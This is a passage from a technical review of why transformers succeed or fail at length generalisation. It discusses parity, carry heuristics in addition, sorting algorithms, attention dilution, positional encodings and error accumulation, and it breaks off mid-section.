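The last row of the table is a simplified flip-flop, where a and b are the two write instructions and e is the ignore instruction. An ordinary transformer's failure on flip-flop strings longer than those in training is therefore weak evidence about which solutions training tends to produce. Liu and colleagues' sparse test is more informative because it did not lengthen the strings, so a transformer could still implement the rule.

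### Why parity is hard

The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of positions where changing one symbol would change the answer. Changing any bit changes the parity, so a string of 101 bits has a sensitivity of 101 for parity. For the question of whether ones outnumber zeros, the average sensitivity of a random string of that length is only about 8, because most strings are not close to a tie.

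Attention has trouble with highly sensitive functions such as parity because its output is a weighted average. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 bits, 50 ones give an average of 0.50, 51 give 0.51 and 52 give 0.52. Later layers must convert these values to "even", "odd" and "even", which requires a function that changes direction at every step. At 1,000 bits, the steps are ten times smaller, so the function learned for 100 bits no longer works.

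Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that transformers with highly sensitive outputs occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights, where a small change to the weights ruins the solution. Training moves through this space in small steps, so it tends towards less sensitive functions even when some setting of the weights would compute parity. Zhou and colleagues give the related reason that a model cannot be expected to learn sums larger than any in its training data.

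Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure, though. In the simplified flip-flop, if the three symbols are equally likely, only about 1.5 positions matter on average, however long the string is. These are the last symbol other than e and any e's after it.

### Exact shortcuts

Parity also shows how a model can be exactly right at one length and wrong at another. A finite automaton, the kind of machine that recognises regular languages, reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd, and takes T steps to read T bits, so a 500-bit string takes 500 steps. A six-layer transformer cannot carry out that many steps in sequence.

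*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, shows that a transformer can simulate an automaton without processing the symbols one at a time. Each symbol acts as a function on the states. In parity, a one swaps the two states and a zero leaves them unchanged. A transformer can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one function remains. For 512 symbols, this takes nine rounds, since 2⁹ = 512. In general, a number of layers proportional to log T is always enough for a sequence of T symbols, and for many automata a constant number is enough. For parity, for example, the model only has to count the ones and check whether the total is even.

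Here, a "shortcut" is an exact solution with fewer layers than the automaton has steps, although in much of machine learning the word means a misleading correlation, such as the ink around skin lesions. An exact shortcut for 512 tokens passes every test at that length, whether the sequences are sparse or dense. But a network with nine rounds of pairing cannot cover 1,024 tokens in the same way. Zhou and colleagues note that such solutions become brittle on out-of-distribution strings. So failure at greater length does not show that the model relied on statistical regularities at the training length.

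### Sparse dependencies and sparse sequences

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* gives a different criterion, proving that an idealised transformer generalises to greater length when each predicted token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. This sparsity of dependencies is a property of the task and is separate from the sparsity of an individual input sequence. In the flip-flop language, for example, the dependencies are sparse even when the string is dense.

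Outside that idealised setting, sparse dependencies are neither necessary nor sufficient for length generalisation. Transformers generalise when deciding whether a's outnumber b's, although the answer depends on every token. They fail to generalise when copying strings over a two-symbol alphabet, where each output token depends on only one input token, because they cannot find the right one. In these tasks, generalisation depends less on how many tokens are relevant than on whether the model can locate them by their content or can count instead of searching.

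### How long must the training strings be?

The theorem for C-RASP guarantees success beyond some length but doesn't specify that length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) looks for explicit bounds. It assumes a learner that receives every string up to some length with its correct answer and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits.

A learner that prefers automata with few states can identify a finite automaton with c states from strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols. The parity automaton has two states, so strings of at most two bits are enough. Parity is therefore hard for transformers because of how they represent solutions, not because short strings contain too little information.

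For one-layer C-RASP programs, the training length needed to generalise grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. Chen and colleagues also found a bound for a restricted class of two-layer programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general. To know when the training strings are long enough, a learner must know by what length any two different programs disagree. C-RASP programs can encode whole-number equations that include multiplication, so a method for computing that length would also decide whether any such equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

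Real computers round their numbers. For transformers that round even inside attention, Yang and colleagues do find a bound, which is exponential in the size of the model. With 20 bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can represent the rule "accept if the string has at least 2²⁰ a's", which gives the same answers as "reject everything" on every string shorter than about a million tokens.

These are worst cases, and many simple tasks need far shorter strings. Even so, length generalisation in experiments is only partial. Yang and colleagues mention models that generalised from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, but accuracy always falls eventually as strings get longer. They suggest that the training strings may have been too short to identify the rule. Attention dilution or the positional encoding could cause the same decline in a model that has learned the rule.

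### A task that should work and doesn't

Theory and experiment conflict most clearly on a capped version of parity, in which the model must accept a string if its number of a's is even and at most k. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can list the allowed cases, so transformers should generalise. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that transformers fail even at k = 50.

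They explain this by the length of the program. For capped parity with a cap of k = 50, the program has to list 26 cases (#a = 0, #a = 2 and so on up to 50), and the list grows in proportion to k. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's only has to store k, which takes about log k bits. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of training strings a learner needs is at most exponential in the length of the program. This bound is exponential in k for capped parity but only polynomial in k for the simple threshold, on which transformers generalised almost perfectly.

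This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' emphasis on short programs, but it is not conclusive. The bound is an upper limit on how many strings an ideal learner needs, and it doesn't establish how many a transformer needs. Sensitivity could explain the same failures, since capped parity, too, changes almost every time an a is added or removed below the cap.

### What written-out reasoning adds

A model can also write intermediate steps before its answer, a method called chain of thought or a scratchpad. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can loop, which it cannot do in a single pass.

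Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit in a parity problem with a letter and trained models to use a scratchpad, writing the label of every 1 followed by the running parity. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with labels a to e, the model writes "+ c − d +", where plus means even and minus means odd. All models trained on strings of up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate on strings of 50. A different scratchpad, in which the model first wrote the last digit of the total, brought no significant generalisation. Adding a scratchpad reduced accuracy at finding the most frequent symbol, a task the models could already do without one. A scratchpad helps only if a short program can compute each of its steps.

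In theory, a transformer that writes out its steps can simulate any computer program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this advantage disappears if the model also has to generalise to greater length. With a fixed set of tokens and standard positional encodings, a task whose written-out steps have a C-RASP program must belong to TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with gates that count. Transformers that don't write out their steps are also limited to TC⁰. Parity is in this class, so the right steps can still make it learnable, but tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably outside it.

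Two operations stand in the way, copying strings with repeats and finding the latest value of something that has changed many times. The second is the flip-flop problem again. Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each. To make copying possible, they give every memory cell its own name, a unique token they call a signpost. To avoid the search for the latest value, the model records changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0, its current value is

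(number of changes from 0 to 1) − (number of changes from 1 to 0)

After the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, subtracting the number of 1→0 changes from the number of 0→1 changes gives 2 − 1 = 1. The model only has to compare counts, which C-RASP allows. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, their idealised learner can learn to simulate any computer program at every length. A real model has a limited context window, so it needs only a limited number of signposts.

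The tests of these formats used transformers with 25 million weights, trained on lengths up to 30. On parity, models that recorded changes generalised well to length 60, while models using a simpler format failed. On the rearrangement task, models with signposts alone generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved this further. However, the reported results cover only the best three of seven seeds, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer strings, so they show that training can find such solutions but not that it usually does.

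The formats also helped three pretrained language models from 2024 and early 2025, the largest of them Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The models did better on logical formulas and rearrangements of up to 30 steps when the example solutions used numbers as signposts. They also reported the final values of variables in code more accurately when comments gave the old and new value at each change, even though they had to answer without writing any steps.

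## Can a model succeed at greater length with a heuristic?

Some transformers fail on longer strings because they cannot represent the rule. A transformer that has learned only a heuristic can still succeed on them, because testers usually generate the strings at random. If the heuristic gives wrong answers only on rare inputs, a random test may contain none of them, even with strings ten times as long as those in training.

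### Adding with a five-column window

When people add two numbers by hand, they work from right to left and carry a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always send a carry to the next column on the left, and two digits that add up to 8 or less never do. Two digits that add up to exactly 9 send a carry only if their column receives one, so the result depends on the columns further right.

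The rule is to look as far right as necessary. A heuristic could look at five columns at most and assume there is no carry if each of the five adds up to 9. It then makes a mistake only if a carry arrives from further right.

When two numbers with random digits are added, 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs in a column add up to 9, so the probability that five given columns in a row all add up to 9 is 0.1⁵. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, as 45 of the 100 pairs do, or if they add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the column to its right. The probability p that a carry arrives therefore satisfies p = 0.45 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.5.

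chance of an error at one position = 0.1⁵ × 0.5 = 0.000005

Suppose a model works out the carry into each digit by looking only at the five positions to its right. This heuristic fails when a carry from further right passes through all five. A sum of two 100-digit numbers has 95 positions where this can happen, each with a chance of about 1 in 200,000, so the heuristic gets about 99.95% of random sums right. At 20 digits it gets more than 99.99% right. A tester who trained such a model on 20-digit sums and tested it on random 100-digit ones would therefore report near-perfect length generalisation. But for 999…9 + 1, with 100 nines, the heuristic returns 94 nines followed by six zeros, while the right answer is a 1 followed by 100 zeros.

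Testing on extremely long sums would eventually expose the heuristic, which gets about 4% of random 10,000-digit sums wrong. But each extra column in the window divides the error rate by ten. With a window of eight columns, the heuristic gets only about one in two million random 100-digit sums wrong.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes adders of this kind. An AI coding agent wrote circuits for addition directly into the weights of two small language models, without training them. It could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. All ten adders it produced scored 100% on a test with 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 30 digits. But the agent reported that each adder has a limited carry window, and that a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can make it fail.

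The perfect scores are unsurprising, because even an adder with a window of five would make only about 0.16 errors on average in those 3,000 sums, and would get every sum right about 85% of the time. These adders show that a known heuristic can pass a length test, but they are not evidence about what training produces, because nobody trained them.

### The Neural GPU

The same problem appeared in trained networks before the transformer. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network that repeatedly combines neighbouring positions and takes more of these steps on longer inputs. The paper reported that it could learn long binary multiplication from examples. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever taught larger networks decimal multiplication by training them on base 2, then base 4, then base 10.

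Their trained adders got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond training, even though a single wrong digit in 100 made the whole answer count as wrong. But they typically failed in binary when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and most became unreliable in decimal after about six. In random sums, a carry travels k places with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ in binary and 10⁻ᵏ in decimal, so carries that long have about a one-in-a-million chance in either base. This is what one would expect if the networks learned to handle only carry lengths that were common in their random training data.

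Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit on carry length but did not remove it. Models trained on these 20-digit sums usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30.

The limit also depended on the seed. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 seeds and measured the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50%. That length was between 7 and 9 places for 94% of the models, at least 33 for about 5%, and 112 for the best model. Tests on random sums would hardly distinguish these models.

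A model that multiplied random pairs of 100-digit numbers with an error rate below 1% failed much more often on highly symmetric numbers and on products that require long carries. A model could also multiply 2 by 2 correctly but fail when each 2 was padded with 99 leading zeros. One trained model got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded single digits wrong. Random 100-digit numbers are dense, so testing on them doesn't cover sparse inputs such as padded digits.

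Models trained with different seeds failed on different padded pairs. Price and colleagues note that averaging several models would remove these errors. All the models consistently failed on long carries, so averaging would not remove those errors.

### Carries in transformers

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison on transformers. Their models failed on longer sums until the researchers added index hints, letters that mark digits of the same place value in both numbers. They then tested the models on random sums and on sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000.

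With index hints, models generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer from left to right or in reverse. On 50-digit sums with the longest carry chain, Zhou and colleagues saw no length generalisation in the left-to-right format, but most runs in the reversed format were perfect once training included lengths above 40.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains why the order in which a model writes the digits matters. If a column adds up to 9, a 0 already written there means that a carry arrived and moved on, while a 9 means there was no carry. A model that writes in reverse therefore never has to look back more than one column, whereas one that writes from left to right may need every column before it can write its first digit. Random sums almost never require that.

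Zhou and colleagues got the left-to-right format to work by changing the training data. For each example, they first chose the length of the carry chain, with all lengths from zero to the full length of the number equally likely. They then chose a random sum with a carry chain of that length. Models trained this way generalised to longer sums, even those with the longest carry chains.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez also found that rare carry chains cause most of the errors. An earlier paper by Quirke and Barez, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), had analysed a one-layer model that got 99% of sums right but gave 555 + 446 as 901 instead of 1001. In the later paper, the researchers trained models with two or three layers, looked for sums the models got wrong, and added more long carry chains to the training data. Of 46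 models, 29 then made fewer than ten errors on a million questions. The test numbers were the same length as those in training, so the results show that the models can handle long chains, not that they generalise to longer numbers.

A short window can also explain errors at a fixed length in pretrained language models. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested three-digit addition on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which generate answers one digit at a time, from left to right. They suspected that the models use only the next column to predict a carry, and tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The models were good at predicting the first digit when the tens column determined whether there was a carry. They often failed when the tens added up to 9, both with a carry from the units (246 + 155) and without one (256 + 142). The sums without a carry are an important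 control, because a model that always predicted a carry would get the sums with one right.

Their other argument is weaker. They calculate that a one-column window would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With uniformly random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the prediction drops to 95%. Three of the four measured scores are above that, so the models may do somewhat better than the pure heuristic.

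Newer models still make mistakes with carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all did poorly as numbers grew longer. Between 63% and 92% of these three models' errors came from misaligned digits or wrong carries at columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10. Such columns make up 19% of a random sum, so longer random sums expose this weakness, unlike one that appears only after five 9s in a row.

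However, carries do not explain every failure on longer sums. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found no significant difference between groups of sums with different carry patterns. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reported that almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. But if the digits are uniformly random, about 98% of 20-digit sums fit that description, so the failures may have been unrelated to carries.

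### Two ways to sort a list

In random addition, a run of 9s is equally unlikely at every position, however long the numbers are, but in sorting, some inputs that are rare in short lists become common in longer ones. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that this change separates two kinds of solution that look identical at the training length.

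The transformers had two layers, one attention head per layer and no positional encoding. Each model was given a list of 16 different whole numbers between 1 and N and had to write them in ascending order. N was 128, 256 or 512, depending on the experiment. Every training step used new random lists, and the models reached near-zero error.

One attention layer is enough for this task, so the researchers checked whether the models used both of theirs. They removed (ablated) the second layer's attention from each trained model and tested it again. Some models, which the researchers call single-stage, still sorted every list. Others, which they call two-stage, sorted almost none. Removing the first layer's attention made every model fail.

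The two-stage models stayed almost perfect on longer lists, up to the longest possible list, which contains all N numbers. The single-stage models had also been perfect on lists of 16, but they did not generalise to longer ones.

### Longer lists are also denser

Part of the explanation is how crowded the numbers are. Suppose a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N. For any number in the list except N, the successor (the next whole number) is one of the N − 1 other numbers, K − 1 of which are in the list. The chance that the successor is also in the list is therefore (K − 1)/(N − 1). The table gives this chance for N = 512, along with two related measures of crowding.

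| Numbers in the list (K) | Chance that a number's successor is present | Average gap between neighbours | Chance that the next three whole numbers are all present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3% | 30 | 0.002% |
| 64 | 12% | 7.9 | 0.18% |
| 256 | 50% | 2 | 12% |
| 512 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

A longer list from the same range is therefore also denser. The last column shows that clusters become common much faster than single pairs do. A list of 16 contains about 0.5 pairs of consecutive numbers on average, so the single-stage models must have handled isolated pairs to score perfectly in training, but large clusters were practically absent.

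Gatmiry and colleagues tested density without adding length by giving the models lists of consecutive integers in random order, such as 41, 38, 40, 39. Single-stage models could not sort even short lists of this kind, but two-stage models could. In another experiment, with N = 256, they varied the length of the training lists. When trained on lists of 32, single-stage models had 89% accuracy on fully consecutive lists and two-stage models had 100%. Such lists had an expected frequency of about 10⁻³⁹ in training. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 also reached 100%, presumably because small gaps were more common in their training data.

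### How the two-stage models cope

To write each number, a model must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. In single-stage models, attention gives some weight to several nearby candidates, and the researchers think later parts of the network then choose among them. At eight times the training length, an average of 8.7 tokens each received more than 4% of the attention weight in single-stage models, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage model.

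The researchers argue that the two layers specialise in different gaps. When they removed the second layer's attention, most two-stage models still predicted the next number correctly at a gap of 1. To test causation, they forced one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number and recorded how often the model then wrote that number. At a gap of 1, changing either layer could change the answer. At a gap of 20, changing the first layer's direct effect on the output did almost nothing, while changing the second layer's attention made the model write the wrong number nearly every time.

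They also propose that the first layer helps the second by giving it a rough upper limit for the next number. When the current number was 250 and they forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer usually gave most weight to a number between the two. This is consistent with the proposal, but the pattern failed when the larger number was very close to 250. Long lists have such small gaps, so an upper limit may help at moderate lengths but probably doesn't explain success on the longest lists.

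Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution a model learned by changing the size of its initial weights. With N = 128 and both layers initialised at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 models were two-stage. All were two-stage when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none were when the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012 instead. Most models altered this way generalised as expected for their type, although some did worse when the second layer's scale was too large.

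The single-stage models' failure depends on the small architecture. When the researchers gave each layer two attention heads, every model they tested generalised to longer lists, including those that didn't need the second layer. Needing only one layer is therefore not a reliable sign of a heuristic.

### Finding the minimum reverses the result

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture to report only the smallest number in a list. The training lists had 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. The pattern reversed, and the single-stage models generalised better to longer lists.

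The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, and longer lists exposed this weakness because they contain more such numbers. A random list of 16 has, on average, only about 0.2 other numbers within 50 of the minimum, while a list of 1,024 has about 12.

Single-stage models coped better with crowding but worse with duplicates. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the second-smallest number has a score of a₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

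exp(a₁) > n × exp(a₂), or equivalently a₁ − a₂ > log n

This is also dilution, caused by duplicates. The researchers suggest that a second layer may help, but they did not analyse these models as closely as the sorting models. In a third task, paying out an amount in coins, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the solutions did not fall into two clear groups.

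These results make it hard to predict length generalisation from how simple a solution is. Generalisation depends on which inputs the solution fails on and whether those inputs become more common in longer sequences.

### Separating length from rare cases

A tester can avoid this confusion by controlling how often the test includes the rare inputs on which the suspected heuristic and the rule differ. One set of tests raises the share of these inputs at a fixed length, as Liu and colleagues' sparse flip-flop test does. Another keeps their share fixed and varies only length.

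For addition, the tester could use 100-digit sums with runs of 9s of every length, each with a carry arriving from the right. An adder with a five-column window would get runs of up to four right and fail on longer ones. The tester could then keep the longest run at four columns and increase the numbers from 20 digits to 1,000. The adder would still get every sum right, so any drop in the tested model's accuracy would come from length or some other weakness.

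*The Confidence Shortcut* applies the fixed-length design to masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Its standard test has 10,000 random 32-digit sums, but only two or three would be expected to contain a run of five or more 9s, so the paper also tests 500 sums for each minimum run length.

For sorting with N = 512, the tester could choose a random block of 32 consecutive integers and draw 16 numbers from it. The chance that a number's successor is present is 15/31, or 48%, about the same as in a list of 256 numbers from the full range. If a model fails on these short, dense lists, density alone can cause the failure. If it succeeds on them but fails on the lists of 256, length is the more likely cause.

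In this task, length can vary without changing the average gap only when the lists are dense. A list of 256 numbers with the average gap seen in training, about 30, would need a range of roughly 7,700 numbers, and the model has no tokens for numbers above 512.

### What these tests can miss

Constructed inputs can be easier than the natural cases they represent because they have regularities of their own. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on several constructed types of sum. Accuracy was highest (96.8% to 100%) when a carry travelled through every column, and lowest (65.6% to 73.8%) on sums whose digits resembled a long carry chain but did not form one. Testing only the longest chains would have missed the type of sum the models got wrong most often.

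A model that gets all 500 test sums of one type right could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6% on that type, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the range tested. Some Neural GPUs, for example, handled carries of 20 places but not of 30.

The most serious limitation is that a tester may not think of the right rare case. The two-stage sorting models passed the tests for both length and small gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues then built lists with one wide empty interval and found that every model, single-stage or two-stage, worked up to some gap size and then failed abruptly, although the two-stage models usually handled larger gaps. By the definition used here, the two-stage models have therefore also learned a heuristic. Longer random lists would never reveal this, because large gaps become rarer as a list grows.

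## Can a model fail at greater length although it has the right rule?

The two-stage sorting models passed a length test using a heuristic. A model can also fail such a test despite having the right procedure, because it makes more execution errors as sequences grow. Its wrong answers look the same as those of a model with the wrong procedure, so a tester has to find the fault and check whether the same model answers correctly once that fault is removed.

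### Attention dilution

Suppose an attention head has to retrieve one token out of n, and that token's score exceeds each of the others by m. Softmax then gives it the following share:

weight on the right token = eᵐ / (eᵐ + n − 1)

With a margin of m = 6, the weight is 0.86 for 64 tokens, 0.44 for 512 and 0.09 for 4,096. A weight of 0.9 requires a margin of 6.3 for 64 tokens and 10.5 for 4,096. The required margin grows with log n, by about 0.7 for each doubling of the length. Training on 64 tokens does little to push the margin as high as 10.5.

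A small attention weight on the right token doesn't always cause an error. Suppose each token carries a value of +1 or −1, the right token among 4,096 has a weight of 0.09, and the others share the rest equally. If the other values are random, they nearly cancel out and typically contribute about 0.014, so the weighted average still has the right sign. If more than about 55% of the other values have the opposite sign, the average has the wrong sign.

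*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that ordinary transformers cannot avoid dilution. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest attention scores is at most δ, no token in a sequence of n tokens can have an attention weight above e^δ / n. With a finite vocabulary, the trained model's parameters put a fixed limit on δ, so every head that attends to the whole sequence must eventually spread its attention as n grows.

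How soon this happens depends on δ. When the researchers gave the language model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across its heads. At that value, no token can receive more than about 7% of the weight. The largest δ was 14.8, and a head with that gap could still focus on one token among a million.

They also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report its class. Each set used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 70.1% at 512 and 22.6% at 4,096.

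Several later designs reduce dilution:

- **Scaling with length.** *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for data in tables, describes Scalable Softmax, a method that multiplies every score by s log n, where each head learns its own s. In the formula above, eᵐ becomes n^(sm), so the right token's weight approaches one whenever sm is greater than 1.
- **Weights of exactly zero.** *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can ignore tokens completely, and proves that its attention pattern can stay the same at any length.
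- **Rescaling the output.** *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) normalises the output of attention, which helps if the signal has shrunk but still points the right way. Over 100 seeds, this improved accuracy on sequences longer than those in training.

These designs show that the mechanism, not the task, causes dilution, but they don't show whether a model trained without them has learned the rule.

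### Lowering the temperature of a trained model

Temperature is a number that divides every score before softmax. Halving it doubles every gap between scores, and as it approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets all the attention. A tester can remove dilution from a trained model by lowering the temperature, without changing the model's parameters. If the right token already has the highest score, accuracy should recover.

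Veličković and colleagues tried a milder version, which lowers the temperature when a head's attention is too spread out. Accuracy at 4,096 items rose only from 22.6% to 24.9%. They warn that a temperature of zero can reduce accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

Mohsenvand (2026) separates the two faults on the same task in *Attention at Absolute Zero*. A similar softmax network, trained on sets of up to 16 items, was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, even at a temperature of zero. The scores it had learned rose with an item's size but also depended slightly on the item's class, with a bias of 0.2% to 0.6% of the full range of sizes. In a set of 16, items adjacent in size are about 6% of the range apart on average, so the bias rarely matters. In a set of 4,096, they are about 0.02% apart, so the network often picks an item from a favoured class instead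 of the largest one.

A second network compared items directly and counted how many others outranked each one. Mohsenvand trained it with a soft count, in which each comparison contributes a fraction instead of a whole number. With the soft count, it was right on 42% of sets of 4,096 items. At a temperature of zero, which makes each comparison contribute a whole number, the same weights were right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size and with every seed. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and the soft count caused almost all of its errors at 4,096 items.

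The two networks had similarly poor accuracy on large sets, but only the second had a procedure that worked on sets of that size. That network was built for comparing items, so its success does not show that ordinary transformers usually learn the right comparisons.

Mohsenvand also varied the temperature gradually in a task based on the card game SET, where a model must decide whether two cards on the table complete a valid triple with a given card. Models trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0% on tables of 364. When he multiplied their scores by 2, 4 and 8, accuracy rose to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, the steady improvement that dilution predicts.

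### Positions absent from training

If a model learns a separate vector for each position and its training strings have 50 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 51. The model may fail at that position even if its rule would work with a usable vector. Other position encodings can serve as controls because they differ in what is new to the model about a longer sequence.

| Encoding | How it marks position | What is new on longer sequences |
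|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | One vector for each position | The vectors for later positions |
| None | The model infers order from the mask on later tokens | No new position signal, but the model must infer order among more tokens |
| Relative, such as ALiBi | Lowers a score in proportion to the distance between two tokens | Larger distances |
| Relative and rescaled, such as FIRE | Uses distance on a logarithmic scale, relative to the length so far | Little, since the rescaled distance stays between 0 and 1 |
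| Randomised | Draws increasing positions at random from a range longer than any test string | Tokens closer together within a familiar range |

With randomised positions, a training string of five tokens might have positions 3, 17, 18, 40 and 92. If a model trained this way still fails on longer strings, unfamiliar position numbers cannot be the only cause. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports a related control. The researchers randomly shifted positions during training so that the model saw every position used in the test. Length generalisation improved but remained imperfect, and removing the positional encoding gave similar results.

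However, each encoding used as a control also changes what a model can learn easily. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* compared encodings on addition, using index hints, reversed answers and training sums of up to 40 digits. With FIRE and randomised positions, the best of ten models was right on more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Models with no encoding, with RoPE or with KerpleLog, another relative encoding, became visibly less accurate after 60 digits. Randomised positions improved the results with FIRE but worsened them with KerpleLog.

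The errors also differed. Models with the other encodings often failed to find where the sum began or ended and stopped too early. Models with FIRE made no systematic mistakes. Excluding two runs that got almost nothing right, over 90% of their wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and these digits were spread fairly evenly over the number. One would expect this pattern from a model that has the right procedure but occasionally makes an error in applying it.

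### Why seeds differ so much on addition

The 98% score comes from the best run, not a typical one. All ten FIRE models had near-zero training error and perfect in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. They started from different initial weights but saw the training data in the same order. A further test combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders, and both factors affected accuracy on longer sums. Using a model with ten times as many weights did not noticeably reduce the variation.

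Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so it can exaggerate differences between seeds, as whole-string scores did for flip-flops. If errors are independent, a model with 99.98% accuracy per digit gets 98% of 100-digit answers right, while one with 99% accuracy per digit gets only 37%. Two seeds could therefore get very different scores even if they learned the same procedure with slightly different precision.

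That cannot explain the two runs that failed almost completely. Nor can the task be beyond the architecture, since the architecture, task and data were the same across runs. These models may have learned another procedure, or an encoding of position that stops working at some length. Exact match alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a tester should also report accuracy per digit and where the errors occur.

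### Sharp attention on the wrong token

Dilution and unfamiliar positions affect a model's attention differently. *Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of five tasks that makes the difference visible. For every output token, a reference pattern marks the earlier tokens that the model needs. To reverse "abcd", for instance, a model needs the d for its first output and the c for its second.

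They fine-tuned three small language models, meaning that they trained existing models further on these tasks. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were as follows.

| Task | Lengths in training | Longer test | Exact match at training lengths | Exact match on longer test | Single tokens right on longer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 1–10 characters | 11–50 | 95.8% | 53.8% | 96.2% |
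| Adding two numbers | 1–4 digits | 5–10 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 64.8% |
| Multiplying two numbers | 1–3 digits | 4–6 | 86.0% | 0% | 73.9% |
| Flip-flops with two stored bits | 10 instructions | 11–100 | 100% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Translating symbols with a given table | 5 symbols | 10–20 | 94.0% | 0.5% | 65.3% |

On reversal, the high token score and low exact match suggest that the model's procedure still mostly works. On addition and multiplication, the token scores are too low to be explained by occasional errors. In the translation task, the table also grew from 5 entries to between 10 and 50, so length was not the only change.

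Some heads in the reversal models followed the reference pattern at training lengths, but on longer strings their attention landed on a distant, irrelevant token. The attention stayed sharp, whereas dilution would have spread it out. Spiegel and colleagues suspect RoPE is the cause, because longer strings contain distances for which the model never learned how a query and key should match.

Researchers tested whether attention caused the errors by selecting heads that followed the reference pattern at training lengths and adding extra weight to the reference tokens on longer strings. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points, so the parts of the model that use the retrieved token still worked.

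But this repair is weaker evidence that the model has learned the rule than a change of temperature. It directs the model's attention to the right character, and finding that character is most of the task in string reversal. A model that had learned only to copy whatever it attends to could show the same improvement. The researchers also chose the number of heads and the added weight to maximize accuracy.

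Misplaced attention does not explain every error. In an earlier version of *Attend or Perish*, the fine-tuned Llama model gave the needed tokens more attention on wrong flip-flop answers (38%) than on right ones (19%). But the model made very few errors on that task, so the 38% figure comes from a small sample.

### Errors that accumulate over steps

A procedure with many steps can fail even if every step is almost always right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per step, it completes 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. The number of steps at which success falls to one half is

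H = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives 69 steps for p = 99%, 693 for 99.9% and 6,931 for 99.99%. No constant error rate above zero can support tasks of unlimited length, as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out. To keep the same success rate when a task becomes ten times longer, a model has to make about one tenth as many errors per step.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how language models carry out long tasks when the prompt supplies both the plan and the necessary knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each word. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

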